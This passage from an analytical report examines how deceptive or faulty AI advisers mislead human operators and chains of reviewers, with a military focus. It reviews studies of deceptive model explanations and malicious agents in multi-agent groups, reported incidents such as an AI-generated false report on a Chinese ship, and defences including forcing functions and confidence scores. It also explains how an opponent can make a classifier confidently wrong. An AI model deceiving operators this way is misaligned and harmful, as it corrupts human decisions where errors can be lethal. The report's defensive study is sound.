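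The models were also at a disadvantage because they did not see the trivia questions, since the researchers expected them to know the answers already. They could judge an answer only by people's past results and the conversation, so the test doesn't show how well a model would do if it could check the facts. Giving models the chat logs improved their scores, which suggests that the way people talk about an answer gives information that their past results do not. All four models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

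Groups made up entirely of language models have similar problems. *Among Us* (2026) put malicious models into groups of cooperating models, and performance fell by about 7% on reasoning tasks and 8% on safety tasks. *When collaboration fails* (2026) found that adding more models or more rounds of debate did not reliably reduce the influence of a persuasive deceiver. These results justify caution about using a panel of models to check an adviser, but they are weak evidence of how people would react to the same deceiver. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) have since studied how to find the compromised member.

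### Damaging trust in a good adviser

An opponent can also gain by making the operator distrust a good adviser, as the invented team's error rates showed. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this attack on 225 people recruited online.

Participants identified birds in photographs, choosing from nine kinds such as sparrows and gulls. For each photograph, they gave their own answer, saw an image classifier's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The classifier was 96% accurate on unaltered photographs.

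The researchers had altered five of the first 16 photographs to make the classifier wrong, so the participants saw an adviser that was right at most 69% of the time. The remaining ten photographs were unaltered, and the classifier identified them all correctly. Nobody told the participants that anything had changed.

The researchers compared classifier errors on randomly chosen photographs with errors on photographs that people tend to feel sure about. They also compared random wrong labels with labels for the bird that the classifier rated least similar to the one in the photograph. The type of wrong label did not significantly affect how much people relied on the classifier afterwards, but people who had seen it fail on birds they felt sure about relied on it less (p = 0.031).

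The classifier was right about all of the last ten birds, so anyone whose final answer differed from it had failed to use correct advice. In these ten rounds, lower reliance therefore means a higher wrongful override rate, b. The damage to trust made people's decisions worse even after the false advice had stopped.

The choice of photographs had a small effect on reliance, explaining about 2% of the variation between participants. The evidence for an effect is modest, because only one of the three measures showed a significant difference. Self-reported trust differed in the same direction, but not quite significantly (p = 0.07). The third measure, how often participants switched to the classifier's answer when their own first answer differed from it, showed no significant difference. It is probably the most direct measure of reliance, because it excludes cases in which participants had already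 reached the classifier's answer on their own.

The experiment also had no group that saw only honest advice, so it can compare two ways of damaging trust but can't show how much trust participants lost in total. For the last ten rounds, Lu and colleagues chose birds that people found neither very easy nor very hard, because differences in reliance would show up most clearly there. The effect might be even smaller on a more ordinary mix of photographs.

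The direction of the result makes sense. People can check an adviser only on cases where they know the answer, so those cases most affect how much they trust it. This is a reasonable test of an ordinary machine, since one that mistakes a gull for a sparrow probably can't be trusted with rarer birds. The test fails under deception, because someone may have deliberately caused the obvious mistakes in a machine that is excellent at everything else.

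### Explanations written to mislead

Machine advisers increasingly give reasons for their recommendations. Honest reasons can help an operator find a mistake, but false ones can hide it.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people in the United States to judge whether statements were true. About half judged news headlines and the others judged trivia statements. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system gave feedback and the person could change the rating. Some people saw only a label, true or false, while others also saw a short explanation written by the language model GPT-3. Half of the explanations were deceptive, arguing that a true statement was false or that a false one was true.

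For headlines, the deceptive label did most of the work:

| Effect on the belief rating (scale of 1 to 5) | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Added effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made the deception roughly 40% more effective. In both rows, the damage was more than twice as large for true headlines as for false ones, so it was easier to make people doubt something true than believe something false. The analysis appears to compare deceptive feedback with honest feedback. If so, part of each gap exists because honest labels helped people, and the harm would be smaller if measured against no feedback.

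There is more reason to be cautious about the title's claim that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones. People changed their ratings more after a deceptive explanation than after an honest one, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. But if someone correctly rates a true headline at 4, an honest explanation can raise that rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. If most people started out closer to the truth, deceptive explanations had more room to change their ratings. Danry and colleagues also did not preregister this comparison.

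The trivia questions are also open to doubt. In one example from the 2024 paper, the statement that an aircraft's "black box" is black is labelled true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange is labelled deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of that paper, reports results only for the 589 people who judged headlines and reaches the same main conclusions.

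People who scored higher on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better at resisting deceptive feedback about headlines. Those who rated themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely than others to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation, though some may have overestimated their knowledge.

Deceptive explanations were less successful at making people believe false headlines when they were logically invalid, by about 0.35 points. For true headlines, the difference was similar in size but not significant. An explanation is logically invalid if it could be true without the label being true. For example, "This aircraft is a fighter because fighters use the airport it came from" is invalid because airliners may use the airport too. Operators could learn to look for this flaw, but that would not help them against an explanation that is logically valid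 but rests on an invented fact.

A newer experiment used explanations from a more capable model and a wider range of subjects. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right, and the other 30 were wrong but came with explanations defending them. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

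In about 65% of cases, participants said that the explanation was the main reason for their rating. In those cases, average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance. When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, they were clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Average trust was then 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones, though 4.47 is still above the middle of the scale.

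The difficulty of the question made a large difference:

| Question | Average trust, right answer | Average trust, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Medium | 4.88 | 4.79 |
| Hard | 4.52 | 4.72 |

On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The same happened in medicine and biology (average trust was 5.10 for wrong answers and 4.76 for right ones) and in business. People were much better at telling them apart in mathematics (3.95 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones), perhaps because a reader can find an error by following the calculation, without knowing other facts.

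Overall trust was nearly tied, but there was a clear difference on easy questions. If the three levels of difficulty had equal weight, the overall gap would be about 0.4 points instead of 0.06, although the figures by difficulty may also include ratings that people based on their own knowledge. The last row of the table is the most worrying because an operator probably needs advice most on hard cases.

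But the participants only reported their trust and did not have to make a decision, so the results don't give a wrongful acceptance rate. People who rate an answer 4.7 out of 7 might still look for a second source before acting on it. Also, three-quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than most real advisers could give without losing their users.

### Noticing the deception and trusting again

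The results of these experiments are most consistent on detection. People notice false advice when they can judge the answer for themselves, because the question is easy, the calculation is shown or the game later reveals the truth. In *When AI Persuades*, a persuasive explanation did not hide the errors on easy questions. The participants who did worst had little to judge by except the adviser's own words, like an operator who sees only what the machine displays.

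Even good feedback takes time to reveal a deceptive adviser, because honest ones make mistakes too. Suppose an operator considers two possibilities: the adviser is still right 75% of the time, or someone has corrupted it and it is now right only half the time. A wrong answer is twice as likely from the corrupted adviser (0.50 / 0.25), so it doubles the odds of corruption. A right answer multiplies the odds by two-thirds (0.50 / 0.75). An operator who starts with a 5% suspicion and then sees equal numbers of right and wrong answers should update as follows:

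| Answers seen | Chance that the adviser is corrupted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 48% |

After 20 answers, the operator should still be undecided. The Santa Barbara teams had only 15 rounds with the deceptive adviser, so their delay doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. An operator who learns the truth in only one case out of five would need about 100 cases to get as much evidence as those 20 answers gave.

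Algorithm aversion may make people suspicious sooner than this calculation justifies, which can limit the damage from a deceptive adviser. Lu and colleagues' experiment shows how an opponent could exploit the same aversion by making a good adviser fail where everyone can see it.

There is much less evidence on how trust recovers. Fan and colleagues report that trust fell gradually as participants repeatedly caught false explanations, and that runs of honest ones restored it. Each rating depended mainly on the current explanation, with little carried over from earlier questions. Most participants trusted AI in general about as much at the end as at the beginning, although a sizeable minority trusted it less. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the difference in reliance was still measurable over ten rounds of perfect advice, which were too few to show when it would have disappeared.

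The Santa Barbara adviser never became honest again, so that study did not test recovery. A fuller test would give a team honest advice, then deceptive advice, then advice from a repaired adviser, and compare it with a team whose adviser was honest throughout. None of these experiments did that, and none used professionals doing their own jobs.

How quickly trust should return is also unclear. A run of correct advice may mean that someone has repaired the machine, or that the opponent is waiting for a better moment, and the operator can't tell which from the advice alone. Finding and removing the cause of the false advice is therefore a better reason to trust the machine again than ten correct answers in a row.

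## How an error travels through a chain of people and machines

A deceptive adviser does less harm if someone further along compares its advice with better evidence. Most organisations have people who could do this. An intelligence report may go through an analyst, an editor, a headquarters and a commander before anyone acts on it, and any of them can stop it. But if all four depend on the same information, they give much less protection than one would expect.

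### The arithmetic of several checks

Let s be the share of errors that one check misses. If n checks work independently, an error gets through only when all of them miss it:

share of errors that survive = sⁿ

Three checks that each catch half of all errors therefore let through 0.5³, or 12.5%.

Now let c be the share of errors that mislead every check at once, as a single false source can. These common-cause errors all survive, and the checks work normally on the rest:

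share of errors that survive = c + (1 − c)sⁿ

If c is 30%, the result is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.125 = 38.75%, about three times as many as before.

That comparison is a little unfair, because each check now catches only 35% of all errors (half of the 70% it can catch). But if each check still caught 50% of all errors, which means catching 71% of those that don't mislead everyone, 31.6% of errors would survive. An inspector who tested the checks one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them, yet two and a half times as many errors would get through as if the checks were independent.

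Adding more checks to the original example helps very little:

| Chain | Errors that survive |
|---|---|
| Three checks, 30% common-cause errors | 38.75% |
| Four checks, 30% common-cause errors | 34.4% |
| Six checks, 30% common-cause errors | 31.1% |
| Three checks, 15% common-cause errors | 25.6% |

Adding more checks cannot bring the figure below 30%. Halving the common-cause errors helps more than doubling the number of checks. Deception makes this worse because an opponent who knows which source everyone uses will corrupt it, moving c towards 100%.

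The 30% is invented. A real organisation would struggle to measure its own figure, because errors that get past every check tend to be discovered only after an accident.

### How checks stop being independent

The simplest cause is a shared source. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' invented case, for example, the officer, the commander and the lawyer all relied on the same estimate of civilian harm.

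Summaries can also remove the doubts that would have prompted a check. An analyst might write that a ship is probably the one seen in a certain port, that its crates probably came from a certain factory, and that the factory probably makes weapons parts. If each statement has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51%. If a summary drops each "probably", the next reader sees all three statements presented as fact and can't tell that the doubts were removed.

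Readers judge a document partly by its form. A report with the usual headings and markings normally comes from people who have followed a procedure, so it is reasonable to trust it more than a hasty email. A language model can now produce the same headings and markings in seconds, even if no one has followed the procedure.

Several reports that repeat one source can look like corroboration. Suppose an officer thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, then receives five reports supporting it, each of which would be twice as likely to appear if the claim were true. The chance rises to 78% if the reports are independent, but only to 18% if they all repeat one original. In 2005, an American commission examining the intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction found that the president's daily briefings had repeated claims so often that they gave an impression of many corroborating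 reports, when there were very few sources. One of those sources, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, had made up his account of mobile biological-weapons laboratories.

Time pressure strengthens all of these effects, because going back to the original evidence is usually the slowest part of a check. A reviewer who has three minutes instead of an hour can't open the intercepted message or ask for a new photograph, and can only check whether the summary makes sense, which everyone who reads it afterwards can also do.

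### The Chinese ship

An error that CNN reported on 18 September 2026 travelled in nearly all of these ways. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

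The stages below follow Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which both summarize CNN's account.

| Stage | What happened | What it did to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Query | An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest | Nothing yet |
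| Conclusion | The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo | Created it |
| Packaging | The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report | Made it look like a conventional intelligence product |
| Circulation | The report spread within the military | Put it in front of people who had not seen the query |
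| Action | Military aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board | Brought it close to causing harm |
| Late check | Officials examined the underlying intelligence and halted the operation | Exposed it |

The packaging stage added no evidence about the cargo, but it probably made the claim much more convincing. An officer might have asked where a chatbot's answer came from, but in the standard format it looked like the work of an analyst who had already checked. Mixing public and secret information may have had a similar effect, since it could give the impression that two kinds of source agreed when one machine had combined them.

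The whole account rests on unnamed sources. According to Schuler, four people told CNN about preparations to intercept the ship, but only two said aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board. Ynet attributes those details to all four. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been dangerous, but nobody knows how China would have responded.

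CNN's sources described an ordinary machine error and did not report any deception. The late check worked because the officials compared the report with the intelligence behind it and found that the two did not match. If an opponent had planted a false manifest, the report would have matched the intelligence and passed the same check. To expose the lie, the officials would have needed another source, such as someone who had seen the ship being loaded.

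Nobody boarded the ship, but it is unclear whether the safeguards worked, because the check may have come from a routine procedure or from one person who happened to have doubts. If other false reports led to smaller operations and nobody rechecked them, they would not have made the news. One source told CNN that such tools had invented information in other cases since they began to spread through the government, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Several sources said that young analysts in particular were used to the tools and less likely to question them. Other officials pointed to pressure to produce intelligence faster. One source said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster," according to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*.

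There is no common standard for verifying what these tools produce, and different parts of the government use different tools under different rules (Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*). An officer who receives a report from another command may therefore be unable to tell what checks it has been through.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview, reports at least 156 deaths, including 120 children. A Bloomberg investigation counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. President Trump at one point said, without evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike, but NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found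 the United States responsible.

The best-supported part of the explanation is that the military relied on outdated information. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises what more than two dozen current and former officials told Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the compound, and satellite pictures from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes to the site, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

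Targeting officials also relied on satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times report that Bloomberg cited. Images of that age would date from about 2019, after the football field had appeared, so they may have been older than reported or too poor to show the changes. Either way, both the images and the database entry were out of date, so comparing them could not have exposed the mistake.

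The role of AI is much less clear. US Central Command, which carried out the strike, used the Maven targeting system in the campaign. Officials familiar with the inquiry said some of the command's staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to notice outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Both accounts could be true. If staff believed Maven would flag an outdated record and it was not built to do so, they would have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance. That would be an omission error, a form of automation bias, even though the software had worked as designed.

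The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. It is also unclear what a person checked. In March, Military Times described whether a human had verified the target as a central question, and there was no official answer.

People can make this kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military procurement office. The databases the military used to screen for protected buildings still listed the embassy at its old address, so the final checks failed too. Anyone who blames AI for the Minab strike would have to show that Maven led people to skip a check they would otherwise have made, or helped them plan attacks faster than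 they could check the targets.

There is some evidence for the second possibility. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners must have prepared many of them before the war, though, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. Some of the staffing problem predates these tools. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Project Maven, says targeting withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

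The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but has not published its findings. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By mid-October, officials were saying that the investigators' report had been nearly complete for months. Advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, although the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would press the Pentagon to hand over the report. A UN-backed mission has separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime, but its finding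 concerns the attack's legality, not the software. The claim that over-reliance on AI contributed still rests on officials' accounts of the unpublished inquiry.

### A false tweet in a fast market

Nobody has reported deception in either of those cases. But on 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Within about three minutes, the Dow Jones fell by roughly 1% and the companies in the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value. The agency and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Bashar al-Assad's government, claimed responsibility.

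Some trading programs read the news and buy or sell without waiting for a person, and many commentators blamed them for the fall. It is uncertain how much of the selling came from these programs and how much from frightened people. Once prices began to fall, though, a trader or program that had never received the tweet could still follow others who were selling. The sales looked like thousands of independent signs that something was wrong, although they stemmed from the same false message.

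The correction was quick because the claim was easy to check. Reporters were already at the White House, and the president's spokesman could say that he was unhurt. The ship's cargo was much harder to verify from a distance, but preparing the boarding gave officials time to look at the evidence. Many of the market sales were over before anyone could have telephoned the White House.

The market could also undo most of the damage. The index returned to roughly where it had been, though anyone who had sold at the bottom missed the recovery. A military system that responded to a false warning at the same speed might be unable to reverse its actions.

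### Blaming the wrong part of the chain

After a failure, the team has to work out what to fix. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) examines how people do this when they have two machine advisers and see the full result only after a series of decisions.

Participants played a naval battle game in which they commanded an aircraft carrier and five aircraft. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in defence, and the other recommended how many to send against the enemy carrier. Players received new recommendations every minute, had 30 seconds to decide, and played for up to seven minutes. The analysis covers 26 people who each played six games.

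Defence timing had the largest effect on the score. Players did best when they sent defending aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to send several as soon as the enemy arrived. Attack timing mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often attacked later in the next, even when they left their defence unchanged. They were much less likely to do this after a good game (p = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh conclude that players were correcting the wrong part of their strategy and blaming the wrong adviser.

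The first conclusion is better supported than the second. The researchers inferred blame from how people played. They also asked players how much they trusted each adviser and whether it had made bad suggestions, but did not analyse the answers for this study. A player who delayed the attack may have been keeping aircraft in reserve for defence, as Parakh and Feigh suggest. That player would have identified the problem correctly but responded to it poorly.

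The experiment also can't show that delay caused the mistake, because no group received immediate feedback. The games varied in difficulty, so a bad score might reflect a stronger enemy rather than a bad decision. The strategy treated as best was the one that scored highest in the games people played, which may not be the best possible.

A single score at the end of seven minutes gives very little information about which of many decisions caused it. A targeting team that learns months later that it hit the wrong building has even more trouble finding the cause, because it has made many other decisions since and may have changed its staff and software. A team that blames a working sensor for a false report may switch off the sensor and keep using the corrupted source.

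People may also be too quick to blame the human. In four studies with 1,801 participants, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) examined mistakes with moral consequences where it was unclear which member of a pair was responsible. Participants assigned more responsibility to a person who had worked with an AI than to one who had worked with another person, even when they imagined themselves in that position. The researchers think this is because people see an AI as having less freedom to act. The result fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, though participants were judging imagined cases, which is easier than investigating real ones.

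If an inquiry into the ship report blamed only the analyst, it would have the same weakness. Some of the blame may be fair, since the analyst did use the chatbot and circulate the report. But the next analyst would have the same tools, the same pressure to work fast and no common standard for verification.

### One bad adviser, many users

A group is often more accurate than its members because different people make different mistakes. An adviser that misleads them all in the same way removes that advantage. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) compared deceptive AI guidance given immediately with guidance given after a delay.

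With immediate guidance, group accuracy did not rise above 74.1%. Delaying the guidance gave people time to form their own impression first. Individuals still did badly, averaging 61.1% accuracy, but groups of four reached 85.85% and groups of eight reached 100%. The researchers attribute the higher group accuracy to less correlated errors.

This can't be the whole explanation if the groups decided by simple majority. If eight people answered independently and each was right 61.1% of the time, their majority decision would be right only about 73% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. To do much better, they would have to make their mistakes on different cases, so that the wrong answer rarely won, or give some people's answers more weight. A perfect score is also unlikely to be repeated with new people and tasks. It is safer to conclude that forming one's own view early helps a group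 more than it helps an operator working alone, who in this experiment was still wrong almost four times in ten.

Groups of language models have a similar weakness, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two models. If two models are each wrong on 35% of questions, that correlation means both are wrong on about 26% of questions, compared with about 12% if their errors were independent.

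In a 2025 paper, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues examined how one faulty member affects such a group. They inserted mistakes into the work of agents in six multi-agent systems and tested the systems on four kinds of task, including programming and mathematics. The damage depended on how the agents were organised. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed others that could also talk to each other. It fell by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other arrangements, a sequence in which each agent passes its work to the next and a group of equals. The malicious models in the later *Among Us* experiments caused losses within the same range.

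These averages may look small next to the damage that one false report nearly did at sea because the groups mostly had sound members who could work out the answer for themselves, and because the researchers had corrupted an agent rather than the information all the agents used. Huang and colleagues found that an extra agent that reviewed messages could repair most of the faulty agents' mistakes. A reviewer that reads the same poisoned document as everyone else would probably do much worse.

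### Where a check does most good

An organisation can check for errors near the start of a chain, before many people have relied on them, or near the end, where a check can catch errors from every stage. In an invented example, a report passes through five steps, each of which introduces an error into 2% of reports, and the organisation can run only one check.

| Where the check is | Share of its errors it catches | Final reports that are wrong |
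|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 9.6% |
| After the first step | 80% | 8.1% |
| At the end, with the original evidence | 80% | 1.9% |
| At the end, with only the finished report | 10% | 8.6% |

The late check is by far the best of these if the reviewer goes back to the original evidence, but slightly worse than the early check if the reviewer sees only a well-written report. In many organisations the late reviewer probably sees only the report, because the people at the end of the chain are the most senior and have the least time.

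Checking early makes more sense if most errors arise at one known step. In the ship incident, somebody could have compared the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest before the analyst turned it into a report. That would have delayed one analyst, whereas the actual check came after aircraft had taken off. Before a report circulates, an error also has to be corrected in only one document, while a later correction has to reach everyone who read the report or a summary of it, and some of them may go on believing the original.

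The best time to check a database is harder to choose. Updating the Minab record in 2019 would have protected the school from every later plan that used the record. But a military database has far too many entries for staff to re-examine them all every year. They could check a record against newer evidence when someone first proposes to attack the site, and check again shortly before the strike if the plan has been waiting. The first check leaves time to ask questions, and the second catches any changes in between. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir has built tools since the strike to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Those tools might have found the analyst's 2019 note if they could search the separate system, but comparing old records with each other would not reveal a school that none of them mentioned.

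Every check also stops some correct reports. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 2% of them, about 6% never get through, and with ten reviewers the loss is 18%. That loss may be acceptable for a plan to bomb a building, but wrongly rejecting a missile warning can lead to deaths, and the delay may do so even if every reviewer approves. When decisions must be fast, there is time for very few checks, so most of the work has to happen before the attack begins, while there is still time to find out which sensors share a source.

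Going back to the original evidence catches a machine's misreading, as it did with the ship, but it may not catch deception, because an opponent may have fabricated the evidence. If there is time for only one check before an irreversible action, it should use information that did not come through the chain, such as a new photograph, a different sensor or a person who can see the target.

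## What makes a team harder to mislead

A new photograph of the target protects a team only if someone has time to take it and the opponent can't fake what it shows. Time and an informed opponent limit every other defence too. Researchers developed most of these defences against ordinary machine error, and few have tested them on people facing an opponent who knows how the defences work.

The error formula makes defences easier to compare. A defence can reduce how often the machine makes a wrong recommendation (*m*), how often the operator accepts a wrong one (*a*) or how often the operator overrides a correct one (*b*). It can also make the team's checks more independent. Many defences lower *a* mainly by making the operator doubt the machine more, which tends to raise *b*.

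| Defence | What it mainly changes | Time it takes in the loop | How an informed opponent could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | Lowers a | Seconds per case | Show the operator the same false picture |
| Prompts to reflect | Lower a, may raise b | Seconds or minutes per case | Supply false evidence that stands up to questioning |
| Confidence scores | Can move a and b either way | Almost none | Make the machine confidently wrong |
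| Showing sources | Reveals repeated sources | Little to read, more to open | Plant several sources that look separate |
| A different kind of sensor | Makes checks more independent | Little, if it is already running | Fool both sensors, at greater cost |
| Handing hard cases to people | Decides which cases a person checks | Depends on how many cases | Make false cases look easy |
| Bait tasks | Lower m by exposing corrupted members | A share of the team's work | Behave normally except on chosen cases |
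| Practice with faulty systems | Can lower both a and b | None | Use a trick that nobody has practised |

### Judging before seeing the advice

Recording their own judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation can help operators reject wrong advice that contradicts it. In the earlier breakdown, a = h + (1 − h)·w, this can lower w, the share of such advice that they accept, but not h, the share of wrong-advice cases that they would have got wrong alone.

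Recording a judgment before seeing an AI's advice only partly protects people from wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI feedback and could then change it. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 points among students. These figures compare answers before and after the feedback, so they don't show how much worse people would have done if they had seen the feedback first.

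*From Tool to Teammate* compared showing clinicians the AI's answer first with showing it later, and the results slightly favoured showing it first. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone had the highest average score in the trial, so anything that made clinicians follow it more closely would probably have helped them. If the AI were deceived, clinicians who saw its answer first could easily do worse than those who saw it later.

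If recording a judgment added 30 seconds to each three-minute check, the hypothetical team of four reviewers could handle about 69 targets an hour instead of 80. Recording a judgment helps most when an opponent has altered only the machine's input. If the operator sees the same false picture, they will record the wrong answer, and the machine's agreement will look like confirmation.

### Prompts that force reflection

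Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how interface designers have adapted the idea for AI advice under the name "cognitive forcing functions".

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. A comparison group had no AI. The analysis covers 199 people, and these are the results for picking the ingredient:

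| Measure | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Requiring participants to pause or think first reduced their acceptance of wrong AI advice by a quarter. But when the AI was wrong, they were still right far less often than people who had no AI.

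Forcing made almost no difference over all meals, so it probably did some harm when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%, although a drop this small could be due to chance. If the drop is real, forcing would lower a team's accuracy by about four percentage points if its adviser is wrong 5% of the time, and raise it by about five points if the adviser is wrong 40% of the time. Forcing would then help during an attack but do harm if left on permanently.

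The three methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that a 30-second wait works better than a click. People rated the forcing versions as more complex. People who liked a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between designs.

Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a test with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* also found no test of forcing as a defence against manipulation in longer conversations with an AI.

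A 2026 doctoral dissertation reports a much larger benefit in work closer to that of military operators. Its 156 participants did AI-assisted cyber-intelligence tasks that involved intercepted signals, geospatial intelligence or public sources. Some used adversarial questioning, which means challenging a conclusion as an opponent would. Others thought up alternative scenarios, and others used aids for reasoning about probabilities. A control group used none of these interventions.

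Adversarial questioning worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group, and it helped more when the evidence was highly ambiguous. The effect size (d = 1.30) is more than three times that of forcing in reducing over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment (0.36). With only about 39 people in each group, an effect that large needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether the questioning lowered a, b or both.

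Questioning can expose a weak inference, such as the ship report's claim about the cargo, if the operator can examine the evidence behind it, but it helps less against a well-made fake.

### Why confidence scores fail under deception

A machine adviser can show how confident it is in each recommendation. This takes almost no time and can help with ordinary errors, because operators can look more closely at low-confidence cases. The evidence that it improves decisions is thin. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found only two studies. In one, showing the system's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but their performance fell when the system showed high certainty. In the other, explanations of low-certainty recommendations helped experts but not non-experts. Buçinca and colleagues found that an explanation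 with a confidence figure, shown only when the AI was uncertain, did no better than an explanation alone.

Deception makes high scores especially unreliable. Many classifiers give each possible label a score z, then turn the scores into probabilities:

P(label i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier scores an aircraft 2 for "airliner", 1 for "fighter" and 0 for "drone", which gives 67% confidence in "airliner". If an opponent alters the input so that the score for "fighter" rises to 6, the classifier labels it "fighter" with 98% confidence. The confidence is high because it measures how well a label fits compared with the other known labels, not whether the input is genuine. An attacker who searches for the alteration that most favours a wrong label is therefore also searching for high confidence in that label.

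A developer can calibrate the machine's confidence scores so that recommendations marked 90% are right nine times in ten. But calibration depends on past cases and, like the machine's overall record, becomes unreliable when an opponent changes the mix of cases. An operator who has learned to check only low scores would then miss the deceptions that work best on the machine, because those get high scores.

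### Sources and sensors that fail differently

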